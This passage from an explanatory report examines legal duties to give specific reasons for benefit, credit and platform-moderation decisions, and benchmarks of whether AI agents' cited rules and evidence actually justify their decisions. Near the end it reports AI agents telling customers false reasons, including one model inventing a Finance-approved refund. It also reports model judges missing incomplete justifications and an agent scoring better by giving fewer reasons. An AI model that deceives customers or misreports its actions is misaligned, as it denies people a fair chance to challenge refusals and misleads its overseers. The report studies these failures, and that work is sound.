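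Florida had 60 days to send proper notices to people who had lost coverage since March 2023 and had not regained it. WLRN (2026), a Florida public radio station, estimated that there were roughly 500,000 of them. The new notices also had to offer an appeal, with coverage continuing during it, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026). The state had said it could not fix its notices, but it did so within months under the court order, Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*. On November 4, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Howard's ruling and left her order in force.

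Idaho and Florida both argued that giving specific reasons was difficult in practice, but neither argument held up well. Both cases were also slow. The first Idaho plaintiffs sued in 2012 and were still arguing about the wording of the notice four years later. Both states were legally required to give specific reasons, but they sent inadequate notices for years because their software didn't block notices without them.

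### Nevada's drafted rulings

Nevada has bought a language model that drafts the decision itself, whereas the Idaho and Florida systems filled in standard text. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits in Nevada, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. A Google-run tool will review the material from the hearing, check it against Nevada law and draft the ruling, which the referee must approve. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the tool as a retrieval system, which looks up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and supplies them to the model.

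In the department's tests on old appeals, the tool made errors with both the law and the evidence. It sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the department's director, Christopher Sewell, told reporters both problems had been fixed. Google's contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. That is a weak standard for benefit appeals because it allows one wrong decision in ten. It also measures only the decision, and the *RGDT-Bench* results showed that a model can reach the right outcome on incomplete grounds.

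The referee is therefore the main safeguard. Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, and human review may add another 10 to 30. A ruling written without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool saves the most time in complicated cases. In those cases, a referee doing a short review is also most likely to fail to notice an overlooked document. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers might trust the tool too much. A referee who had to match each finding to a page of the hearing record would find it harder to approve a draft without checking it.

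Low accuracy had delayed the tool, but in March 2026 the department planned to start using it within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use and objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that AI wrote the ruling.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Lenders, by contrast, do not have to cite a rule when they turn down a consumer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. They may not simply say that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or scored too low, but they do not have to disclose those standards. The regulation's official commentary even allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short.

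Tajouri and colleagues describe a loan applicant with two recent defaults and a low income. Her notice could list "recent defaults" and "income". She would learn what had counted against her, but not how much each factor counted or what score she needed. She also couldn't tell whether the lender had broken its own policy, because she wouldn't know what the policy was.

In one respect, though, credit law requires more than the Medicaid rule. Under the commentary, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that refused someone because of her defaults may not cite her short employment history instead, even if that would have been an acceptable ground. The Medicaid rule mainly requires a justification, meaning reasons and the regulations that support them, while Regulation B requires part of an explanation, namely the main causes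 of the refusal. An agent subject to both would need to cite a valid clause and give the actual reason for its decision.

Lenders that use machine learning have sometimes struggled to identify the reasons for a decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, responded in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that ticking the nearest item on its sample form is not enough if the real reason is different. This duty comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which contains an exception for algorithms, so the Bureau can withdraw the circulars without changing it.

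### Rights to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both private firms and public bodies. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can contest it, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

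The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the firm's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not.

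The Idaho court took much the same view of spreadsheets, but it wanted the reason for the actual change in a budget. Information about how different data would change the result is more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. Someone may learn that a higher income would have got her the contract without learning that the firm has the wrong income on file. To find that out, she needs the data the firm holds on her, which Article 15 also lets her obtain. The Court also held that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

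These rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling made this harder by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might extend to an agent's recommendation. Many refund disputes would still fall outside Article 22, since losing the price of a household item is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

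Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions aren't fully automated. These systems include ones used to assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Those elements could well include the rule behind the decision, but the article doesn't mention it.

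Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The Commission did not list Article 86 among the provisions to be postponed, but it did list the article that defines which systems are high-risk. If that definition were postponed, it would be doubtful whether anyone could use the Article 86 right in the meantime.

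### The duties compared

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify the legal or contractual ground for each restriction they impose, which goes further than the GDPR or the AI Act. The table compares the other duties.

| Law | Who is bound | What they must name | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Public agencies ending welfare payments | The reasons in advance, then the reasons and evidence after the hearing | A hearing before payments stop |
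| Medicaid notice rule | State Medicaid agencies and, for some actions, nursing facilities | The specific reasons and regulations; courts also require the key facts | A hearing, with coverage continuing in some cases |
| Regulation B | Lenders | The main factors actually used, but no rule | A lawsuit for damages or action by a regulator |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Public and private bodies making significant decisions by machine alone | How the person's data led to the result, but no rule | Usually human review; also a complaint to the data protection authority or a lawsuit |
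| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using certain high-risk AI systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A complaint to the authority that supervises the Act |

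## What happened when platforms had to give a reason for every removal?

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest trial so far of a requirement to give reasons for decisions. Since 2023 it has required the biggest online platforms to give a reason whenever they remove a post, hide a product listing or suspend an account, and since February 2024 it has required the same of other platforms. Platforms must also send a copy of each statement to a public database. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page listed 3.24 billion statements from the previous six months, or about 18 million a day.

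### What the Act requires

Article 17 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons", whether they think the content is illegal or just contrary to their own terms. According to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), the platform must at least describe the restriction, the facts it relied on and any use of automation, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. If it relies on its own terms, it must also refer to the contractual ground and explain why the content is incompatible with it.

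A platform that did all this would give a full stated justification, including the link between clause and evidence, which the Medicaid rule doesn't expressly require. But the Act is vague about how much detail is enough. It requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this standard has no benchmark or official interpretation. In practice, each platform decides for itself how much detail to give.

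The database copy is a form with 35 fields, which the European Commission's *API and Schema* documents. These are the ones that matter most for a citation requirement:

| Field | What the platform enters | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | Either "illegal content" or "incompatible with terms and conditions" | Yes |
| Contractual ground | The term it relied on, in up to 500 characters | Yes, if it relied on its terms |
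| Explanation | Why the content breaks that term, in up to 2,000 characters | Yes, if it relied on its terms |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text of up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Category | One value from a fixed list, such as "self-harm" or "scams and/or fraud" | Yes |
| Keyword | A narrower label from a longer list, such as "phishing" | No |
| Link | The web address of the term or law | No |

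Ranucci and colleagues count 17 categories, 14 for kinds of harmful or illegal content and three for everything else. The Commission's documentation lists 16, omitting "not captured by any high-level category". The server rejects a submission that lacks a required field, a check that Idaho and Florida did not have for their Medicaid notices.

The database leaves out the moderated content. It also omits personal data and the user's options for redress, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the person who receives the statement. Researchers can therefore see how specific a reason is, but they usually can't compare it with the post to check whether it was right. They also can't see the notice the user received, which may have said more.

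### What the platforms wrote

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements that large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms relied on their own terms in 99.8% of the statements and on the content being illegal in only 0.2%. Other researchers often repeat the 99.8% figure, which measures how often platforms chose the first of these two grounds. Ranucci and colleagues in places misread it as the share of statements filed under one catch-all category, which is recorded in a different field.

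A platform's own rule can be specific. Google Shopping's most common ground was "promotional overlay on image", so a seller could see what to remove from the picture. Facebook always cited a violation of section 3.2 of its terms of service, which sets out what users may not share or do and also covers the company's other policies. Section 3.2 is a catch-all clause, meaning a rule so broad that a platform can cite it for almost any decision, so citing it told users almost nothing. Facebook even gave section 3.2 as the legal ground when it had classified the content as illegal.

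Platforms described the facts more vaguely than the grounds for their decisions. In 99.5% of its statements, Google Shopping used one template listing the kinds of information it considers, such as product data and a merchant's past violations. In 98.5% of cases, TikTok wrote that it had acted after an investigation on its own initiative, without saying what it found. Facebook and Instagram each used one sentence for content and another for accounts, saying that the item violated the terms. AliExpress was more specific, telling one seller, for example, that the brand name selected for a particular product was wrong.

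A Google Shopping seller therefore got a usable clause but no evidence. If she thought her picture had no promotional text on it, she couldn't tell from the statement what the system had flagged as an overlay.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, collected 439 million statements from eight social media platforms from the database's first four months. They focused mainly on automation and geography, but they too complain that the stated grounds are machine-like in form and give little usable information. Their main geographical finding was that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. This may help explain why platforms prefer to cite their own terms rather than the law. What counts as illegal still varies between countries, so a platform that relies on the law may need a different reason in each, whereas it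 can cite the same terms everywhere.

These two studies cover the database's first months, and platforms might have improved with practice. In November 2026, Brandes looked at one statement from each of 25 platforms, which he chose by working through a randomly ordered list. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 repeated the ground or the category, or described the review process. Three named a narrower rule without saying what in the item had broken it.

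The other seven gave some reason, though often with little detail. One platform rejected a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", and another restricted an item because it contained pre-owned products. During the coding, Brandes adopted a stricter reading that excludes phrases like "Photo Quality Issue" because they contain no specific fact about the picture. On that reading, 24 of the 25 fail. The one that passed was about a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use, which its developer could easily check.

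The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, but no one else coded them independently. Each platform contributes one statement, so a national marketplace counts as much as Google Shopping, and the result doesn't estimate a share of all statements. Still, the same weakness appears in very different businesses three years after the database opened. Brandes had recorded beforehand that he expected most statements to answer this question in full.

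### The least specific true answer

One explanation is that platforms do as little as they can get away with. Ranucci and colleagues think the form is partly to blame. One of its categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Suppose a marketplace removes a listing for a banned knife. The listing belongs under "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products", but selling the knife also violates the marketplace's terms, so both categories apply and the form has no rule for choosing between them.

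The narrower labels make the overlap worse. One label under the catch-all category, "goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform", could describe the knife just as well. The catch-all also has labels for nudity and adult sexual material. The Commission's list used to have a separate category for pornography, but the version in force since July 2025 does not, so a platform that removes ordinary nudity has little choice but to use the catch-all. Many rules aren't about harm at all, and a marketplace that suspends a seller for failing an identity check won't find a category that fits.

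To see how well the categories match real rules, Ranucci and colleagues collected 447 policy documents from 31 large services and had a language model, GPT-4.1, label each passage with every category that applied. The model used the catch-all 1,330 times out of 6,225, more than any other category, and legal risk and compliance costs can't explain this because a model faces neither. But the labels were unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, she agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels, and with 12% of its uses of the catch-all. The researchers therefore put more weight on the overlaps in the form, which anyone can confirm by reading it. Those overlaps show that a platform can nearly always give a vague answer, but not how often it does so because of the form rather than for convenience.

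Platforms do choose the catch-all category, and they tend to fill a required field with the least specific answer that is still true. On one page of 50 results from the Commission's search tool in July 2026, 43 statements were in the catch-all category, most of them from Google Shopping. One page of results isn't a representative sample, but it fits the pattern in the larger studies.

Platforms have good reasons to behave this way. "This violates our terms" is true of every removal under the terms, so software can insert it without examining the case, and it is hard to disprove. It also avoids the commitment to later cases that Schauer describes. A platform that says it removed a picture because of a watermark tells other users with watermarks what to expect, which it can avoid by citing only section 3.2. A refund agent that only has to cite a clause could do the same by answering every refused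 customer with "refund policy, section 4" and "item not eligible".

The same preference affects whether platforms cite the law or their own terms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that when content breaks both the law and their rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest file it as a breach of their rules. The form has an optional box to mark such content as illegal too. Snapchat was the only one of eight platforms to use it systematically, ticking it in 28.9% of cases. A low count of "illegal content" in the database is therefore poor evidence that platforms remove little of it.

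Both Trujillo and colleagues and Ranucci and colleagues want more of the informative fields to be mandatory. Ranucci and colleagues would also add a field for the kind of rule, such as commercial or procedural, and extra values suited to each type of service. The extra values could help, because they would give the marketplace a true and specific answer to choose. Making more fields mandatory looks less promising, because the explanation field is already mandatory for decisions under a platform's terms, and Brandes still couldn't find the reasons that belong there. One platform in his sample filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". A fixed list of values would have prevented that, unless it included "other".

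Unlike the Commission, an organisation running its own AI agent has the case file, so it can reject a catch-all citation when the policy has a narrower clause that fits the facts.

### Statements that are missing or wrong

Some platforms submitted statements that are worse than vague because they can hardly be true, and some apparently failed to submit millions of statements.

Trujillo and colleagues studied 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the reporting rules. They compared the database with the summary reports that the same eight platforms publish about their moderation. The two should agree, but their figures often differed widely. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, while the database held 170,000. X reported nearly 21 million but had submitted none to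 it. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated.

X's entries were strange in other ways. It labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic (artificially generated) media. It also reported making practically every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

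Checking statements one at a time would not reveal these discrepancies, since each statement has the required fields and permitted values. The researchers found them by examining many statements together and consulting a second source. But the platform wrote both sources, so a mismatch proves only that at least one is wrong or incomplete, not which one.

Sometimes a required field leads a platform to enter false information. In Brandes's sample, one platform didn't know when the content had appeared, but the form required a date. The platform entered the date of its decision so that the upload would go through, and said so in the statement. Most systems that fill a gap this way will not record that they did. An agent that must supply evidence for every refusal needs a permitted way to mark a fact as unknown, or it will be under the same pressure to invent one.

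### Enforcement

Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so a strict reading of Article 17 could change platforms' incentives. Courts can apply the article too, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had breached it by restricting the visibility of a user's account without giving him sufficiently clear and specific reasons.

The German civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in a complaint about Facebook, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that the DSA requires a statement of reasons to give enough facts to identify the specific content at issue and to let users assess and use their legal remedies. Facebook's stock sentences from 2023 would clearly fail that test.

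The Commission's best-known penalty under the Act, a €120 million fine on X, concerned duties other than giving reasons for removals. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the fine dealt partly with researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* how it enforces the related duty to disclose automated decisions to people who report content. Fining a platform for giving vague reasons would be harder to justify than fining it for failing to provide data, because the regulator would first have to say how specific the platform could reasonably have been.

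### Do reasons help the people who receive them?

The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can choose whether to explain a removal. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts and found that explanations lowered the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated notices. Jhaver and other colleagues also surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had just removed, and found that 37% didn't understand why. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

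The analysis of posts was observational, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that moderators explain themselves more often to users who seem willing to learn. It also compared explanations with silence, so it doesn't establish how much better a specific reason is than a vague one. Because it measured compliance, it would count an explanation as a success even if it taught a user to avoid posts like one that a moderator had removed by mistake. The study therefore provides evidence about what Freiesleben and colleagues call recourse, but it doesn't show whether explanations help people overturn bad decisions.

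The complaint figures in HateAid's *Rights without reach* don't fill that gap. HateAid, a German group that supports people who face abuse online, examined 301 pieces of content that its lawyers considered illegal and that it reported to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. When a platform decided against removal, HateAid often used the internal complaint procedure. Its success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. The drop can't be attributed to better or worse statements of reasons, because the complaints came from people who wanted content taken down, not from users whose posts had disappeared, and because HateAid chose the cases itself and says they are not representative.

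In 2024, Facebook took more than seven days to decide half of HateAid's complaints, according to the report. In 2025 it decided 94% of complaints from HateAid within three days, and the share that succeeded fell from 37.5% to 6%. HateAid notes that Meta had loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, although that shouldn't have affected illegal content. On YouTube, HateAid found no internal complaint procedure for reported comments.

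A precise reason does little for users if nobody will consider their reply. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence when they appealed. If the shop had worked that way, the customer whose item was mistakenly labelled final sale could have known which clause to dispute and had a receipt proving the mistake, but been unable to submit it.

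## How complete are the rule-based justifications that models write?

Platforms have an incentive to avoid giving specific reasons, so their vague statements don't show what a language model could write if asked. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving models rules and facts, then grading both the answer and the written reasoning. These tests grade what a justification contains but don't check whether the model used the clause it cites.

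### Five checks

RGDT-Bench, the source of the earlier figure of about 40%, contains four kinds of task. Models answer policy questions, such as whether a buyer can reclaim value added tax on a computer for private use. They also judge whether a contract supports several statements about confidential information, whether a person meets the conditions of an administrative rule, and whether a basketball transaction complies with the NBA's collective bargaining agreement. Zhao and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Qwen families, and each model answered each of the 904 prompts sixteen times.

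To grade the reasoning, another model first listed the claims in each piece, without seeing the answer key or filling in anything the reasoning had left out. A fixed program then used five checks to compare the list with a reference justification. The right-hand column shows how each check applies to the customer who asked for a refund on day 41.

| Check | What the reasoning must do | A refund decision that fails |
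|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Rest each finding on the rule that governs it | Calls the item non-refundable without citing 4.6 |
| Conditions | Give a correct finding on every required condition | Says nothing about whether she reported a fault in time |
| Evidence | Support each finding from the case material | Calls the item a final sale without pointing to the label |
| Aggregation | Combine all the findings as the rules prescribe | Treats 41 days as decisive although 4.3 lifts the limit |
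| Outcome | Reach the right decision | Says she has a right to a refund |

A justification is complete only if it passes all five checks against the same reference. The researchers then measured how often a correct answer came without one:

gap = correct answers with an incomplete justification ÷ correct answers that the program could grade

### What the models left out

The gap averaged 40.2%, ranging from 24.8% for the larger Qwen model to 76.7% for the smaller DeepSeek model. The larger model had a smaller gap in every family, but Qwen's fell only from 25.4% to 24.8% between the 9-billion-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter one. None of the six models was a leading commercial one, so there is no comparable figure for those.

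The incomplete justifications failed most often on rule use (44.5%) and aggregation (41.6%). About a third failed on evidence and about a third on conditions. Many failed more than one check.

In one case, eligibility depended on medical treatment and a likely discharge for disability. The record showed only that the applicant's father had served in the army and lost a leg. The model correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient, since the record contained no evidence of treatment. But it also wrote that he had "likely" been discharged, which the record didn't establish. If the applicant later supplied proof of treatment, a reviewer who trusted that reasoning might approve the claim with the discharge requirement still unproven.

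Models also did worse when they had to find the relevant clauses themselves. In the contract and basketball tasks, completeness fell in eleven of twelve comparisons, by 6.67 percentage points on average, when prompts contained longer stretches of the original document instead of only the relevant passages. Adding a few misleadingly similar passages made little difference. An agent that reads a whole refund manual is closer to the condition with longer prompts.

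The original prompt told models to cite the rules and evidence they relied on, but didn't tell them to cover every condition. Zhao and colleagues tried two stricter versions. One required every condition, rule, piece of evidence and combining step in ordinary prose. The other required the same content in labelled fields, much like those in a decision record. The average gap was 40.08% with the original prompt. The prose version cut it by 1.99 points and the labelled fields cut it by 1.27, but the larger DeepSeek model did slightly worse with both. Mandatory fields therefore made little difference for these models, just as they had made little difference for the platforms reporting to the European Commission.

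These results may not apply directly to notices sent to customers. The program graded the models' written reasoning because their final reply was only a label such as "negative". A notice is a different text, which could be tidier than the reasoning or leave out even more.

### Is the standard too strict?

A justification can fail these checks and still be a sound argument. In one contract case, the model had to consider three conditions and answer "negative" if the contract contradicted any of them. It judged all three correctly, found that the contract contradicted one, and answered "negative". The program graded this as incomplete because the combining step mentioned only the contradicted condition. Zhao and colleagues accept that the argument was sufficient for the answer, but their definition of completeness is stricter.

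Dropping the aggregation check reduced the average gap only to 35.7%. This only partly answers the objection, because the conditions check still requires findings that could no longer affect the outcome. The failure counts are more persuasive, because omitting a condition can be a legitimate shortcut, but a wrong finding is a mistake under any standard. Among correct answers with incomplete justifications, 391 left out a required condition, while 1,237 judged one wrongly.

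Even so, the researchers did not calculate how many justifications fell short of a sufficient proof, so 40% probably overstates how often these models gave seriously defective reasons for a correct answer. A human audit doesn't resolve this, because the three legal professionals who reviewed 720 answers applied the same demanding standard as the automatic grader. Their majority verdict matched the automatic grade 87% of the time.

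The refund policy shows where the extra demand is useful. The agent must establish both that the time limit does not rule out a refund and that the item was not a final sale before it can find that the customer has a right to one, so it can leave little out. It can refuse her by citing only clause 4.6 and the final-sale label. A court that expects reasons on the main issues, but not on every detail, might well accept that shorter justification.

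The customer could still want the rest of the justification. If it cited only 4.6 and she proved that the label was a mistake, the shop could then object to the 41 days. A complete justification would already have settled that point in her favour.

The refusal under 4.2 is worse than an incomplete justification, because 4.3 defeats it. Yet the benchmark's overall grade puts it in the same class as a refusal that cites only 4.6. An organisation testing its own agent should count the two separately, because the first misleads the customer about why she lost, while the second may leave out information she needs.

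### Real quotations that don't prove the claim

An accurate citation can still leave part of a claim unsupported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 medical questions and gave them relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim so that a clinician could check the answer without opening another document.

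Most models could copy text accurately. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini's quotations fully supported the highest share of claims, at 78.3%. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim. The usual problem was that the claim included a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

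When Zhang and colleagues had another model look for missing support in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had mostly stayed within its sources but quoted too little of them. Longer sentences were less likely to be fully supported, but the Claude models trailed GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Explicitly telling models that their quotations must support every point helped most of them somewhat but did not close the gap.

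A refund notice could fail in the same way. Suppose it told the customer that final-sale items are non-refundable "even if faulty" and quoted clause 4.6 exactly. The quotation would not support the words "even if faulty". She would also have to read clause 4.3 to see that the fault report removes only the time limit.

A policy citation therefore needs two checks, whether it leads to a real passage and whether that passage supports the claim. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests both on hospital records. In each of its 750 cases, an agent has to audit one patient's care. All the cases share one library of guidelines, so the agent has to work out which document governs the question. The environment keeps the document and line number of each passage, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to its source.

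In one group of cases, the question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The guideline sets a threshold for the rise in creatinine, a substance measured in the blood. An agent could cite the right threshold but use the wrong evidence, by counting the 48 hours from when a doctor ordered the scan instead of when it took place.

Sixteen agent systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues also counted only the correct verdicts reached without a shortcut that the clinicians had prohibited. These scores were 4.8 to 14.8 points lower, and the systems' ranking changed. In the worst system, about one correct verdict in five involved a prohibited shortcut. That is well below the 40% in RGDT-Bench, but RGDT-Bench also penalises omissions. The systems also gave definite answers too often when the record supported only "indeterminate".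 A panel of three AI systems produced most of the reference verdicts. Clinicians reviewed a sample and decided the 11 cases in which all three disagreed.

Even when the evidence supports every stated reason, the reasons together may not justify the decision. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose among options for a user while someone else feeds them manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements. They scored whether the agent chose the right option and, separately, whether legitimate evidence supported each of its stated reasons individually.

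After training, a small Llama model scored 98.62% on support for its reasons but made the correct decision only 71.26% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, without that training, scored lower on support (85.81%) and higher on decisions (87.87%). Huang and colleagues call the main remaining failure "decision drift", in which the agent ignores the fabricated claims, reasons from genuine evidence and still reaches the wrong conclusion. They found that part of the improvement in support came from the trained models giving fewer reasons, so an agent can raise this kind of score by saying less.

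The refusal under 4.2 would get full marks for support, because it states the delivery date and the time limit correctly. A reviewer who checks each statement against its source will find nothing wrong unless they also check whether another clause changes the result.

### Can another model find the gaps?

Organisations that handle thousands of decisions a day can't have a person read every justification, so they may use a second model to do it. Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators without giving them the reference justification. Fifteen were language models with detailed grading instructions, and three were reward models, which score the quality of an answer.

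The researchers measured the evaluator's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete justification higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 50%, and a perfect evaluator gets 100%.

The best evaluator scored 57.26% on correct answers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.54% on a mixture of right and wrong answers, but only 55.99% when all the answers were right, so much of its apparent skill came from spotting wrong answers, which always count as incomplete. Other judges approved nearly everything. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete justifications but caught only about 10% of the incomplete ones. Three judges gave the reasoning about the soldier's discharge a 90%, 98% and 90% probability of being complete.

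Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Zhao and colleagues' completeness labels helped. It scored 69.24%, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained only on whether answers were correct. At the threshold the researchers chose, it still missed about two-thirds of the incomplete justifications attached to correct answers and wrongly rejected about 16% of the complete ones. The training and test data also covered the same four kinds of task, so an organisation with a different policy would probably need its own labelled examples.

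A judge's ability to detect faults also depends on what it is shown. *trajectory-judge* used a simulated refund desk and planted single faults in otherwise correct runs. Some faults, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often, so it was responding to the kind of case and not detecting the faults.

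When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. The study added an invented promise, in one of four wordings, to each of 50 replies. The judge caught one wording in all eight replies that used it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 replies. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all the steps and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92%. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and stronger models may do better.

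Model judges do seem reliable on narrower questions. In the medical study, the judge's ratings of whether a particular quotation supported a particular claim agreed closely with those of two human annotators, although both annotators had co-written the paper. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between human and model ratings of support for individual reasons. Noticing that a relevant clause is missing is harder than comparing a sentence with a supplied passage, because the judge must first work out what the whole policy requires. This is a reason to give model judges small comparisons and leave the list of required conditions to separate software or a person.

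### When the stated rule is wrong

So far the rules have been reliable, but the models have applied or cited them badly. An agent can also misstate the policy to a customer.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, concerned a man who asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which stated that travellers could not claim the reduction after travelling. He bought his tickets, and the airline later refused the refund. The airline argued that he could have followed the link and found the correct rule. The tribunal held that he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found the airline responsible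 for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot linked to a real page that contradicted its claim. Checking for broken links would not have caught the error, but comparing the answer with the linked text could have caught it before the customer bought a ticket.

Checking a citation against its source works only if the source is authoritative. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* placed false statements in the records of simulated companies. One internal wiki page falsely stated that a customer's open support tickets were on hold and that nobody should count them. Nineteen models each did the task three times, and the page misled them in about three-quarters of the runs. An accurate quotation from this page would have passed the check, so a reviewer would also need to know which documents count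 as policy and who may change them.

Sometimes the organisation itself supplies the false reason. In the refund task described earlier, the operator instructs the agent to say that a refused request is with Finance. In another task, the operator wants customers to hear that engineering is working on a fault that the engineers have decided not to fix. A customer who gets either message thinks the company hasn't decided yet, so she doesn't know there is a refusal to challenge.

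Models don't always follow such instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each committed no violations in 18 runs across the group of six tasks that includes the refund task, so neither gave customers the false message about Finance. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of its 18 runs, though the benchmark reports no separate result for the refund task. Models also invented reasons without being told to. In a task about an outage, one model told a customer that Finance had approved a full refund, when the records showed no approval and the model had never contacted Finance.

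## Did the model use the clause it cites?

Suppose two refund agents receive the day-41 request and send the customer the same notice, refusing a refund under clause 4.6 because the item was a final sale. One agent refused because of 4.6, while the other refused because 41 days seemed too long and then looked for a clause to support that. Both notices would pass every check described so far.

Clause 4.6 supports the refusal, so both citations are correct, but only the first is faithful, because only the first agent's decision depended on the clause. The usual test for dependence is to change something and run the model again. If the shop deleted 4.6, the first agent would grant the refund and the second would still refuse. This matters to the shop in practice because the second agent will also refuse a customer who reported a fault in time on an item that was never a final sale. Whether an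 unfaithful citation wrongs a customer who got the right result is a separate moral and legal question.

### Right for the wrong reason

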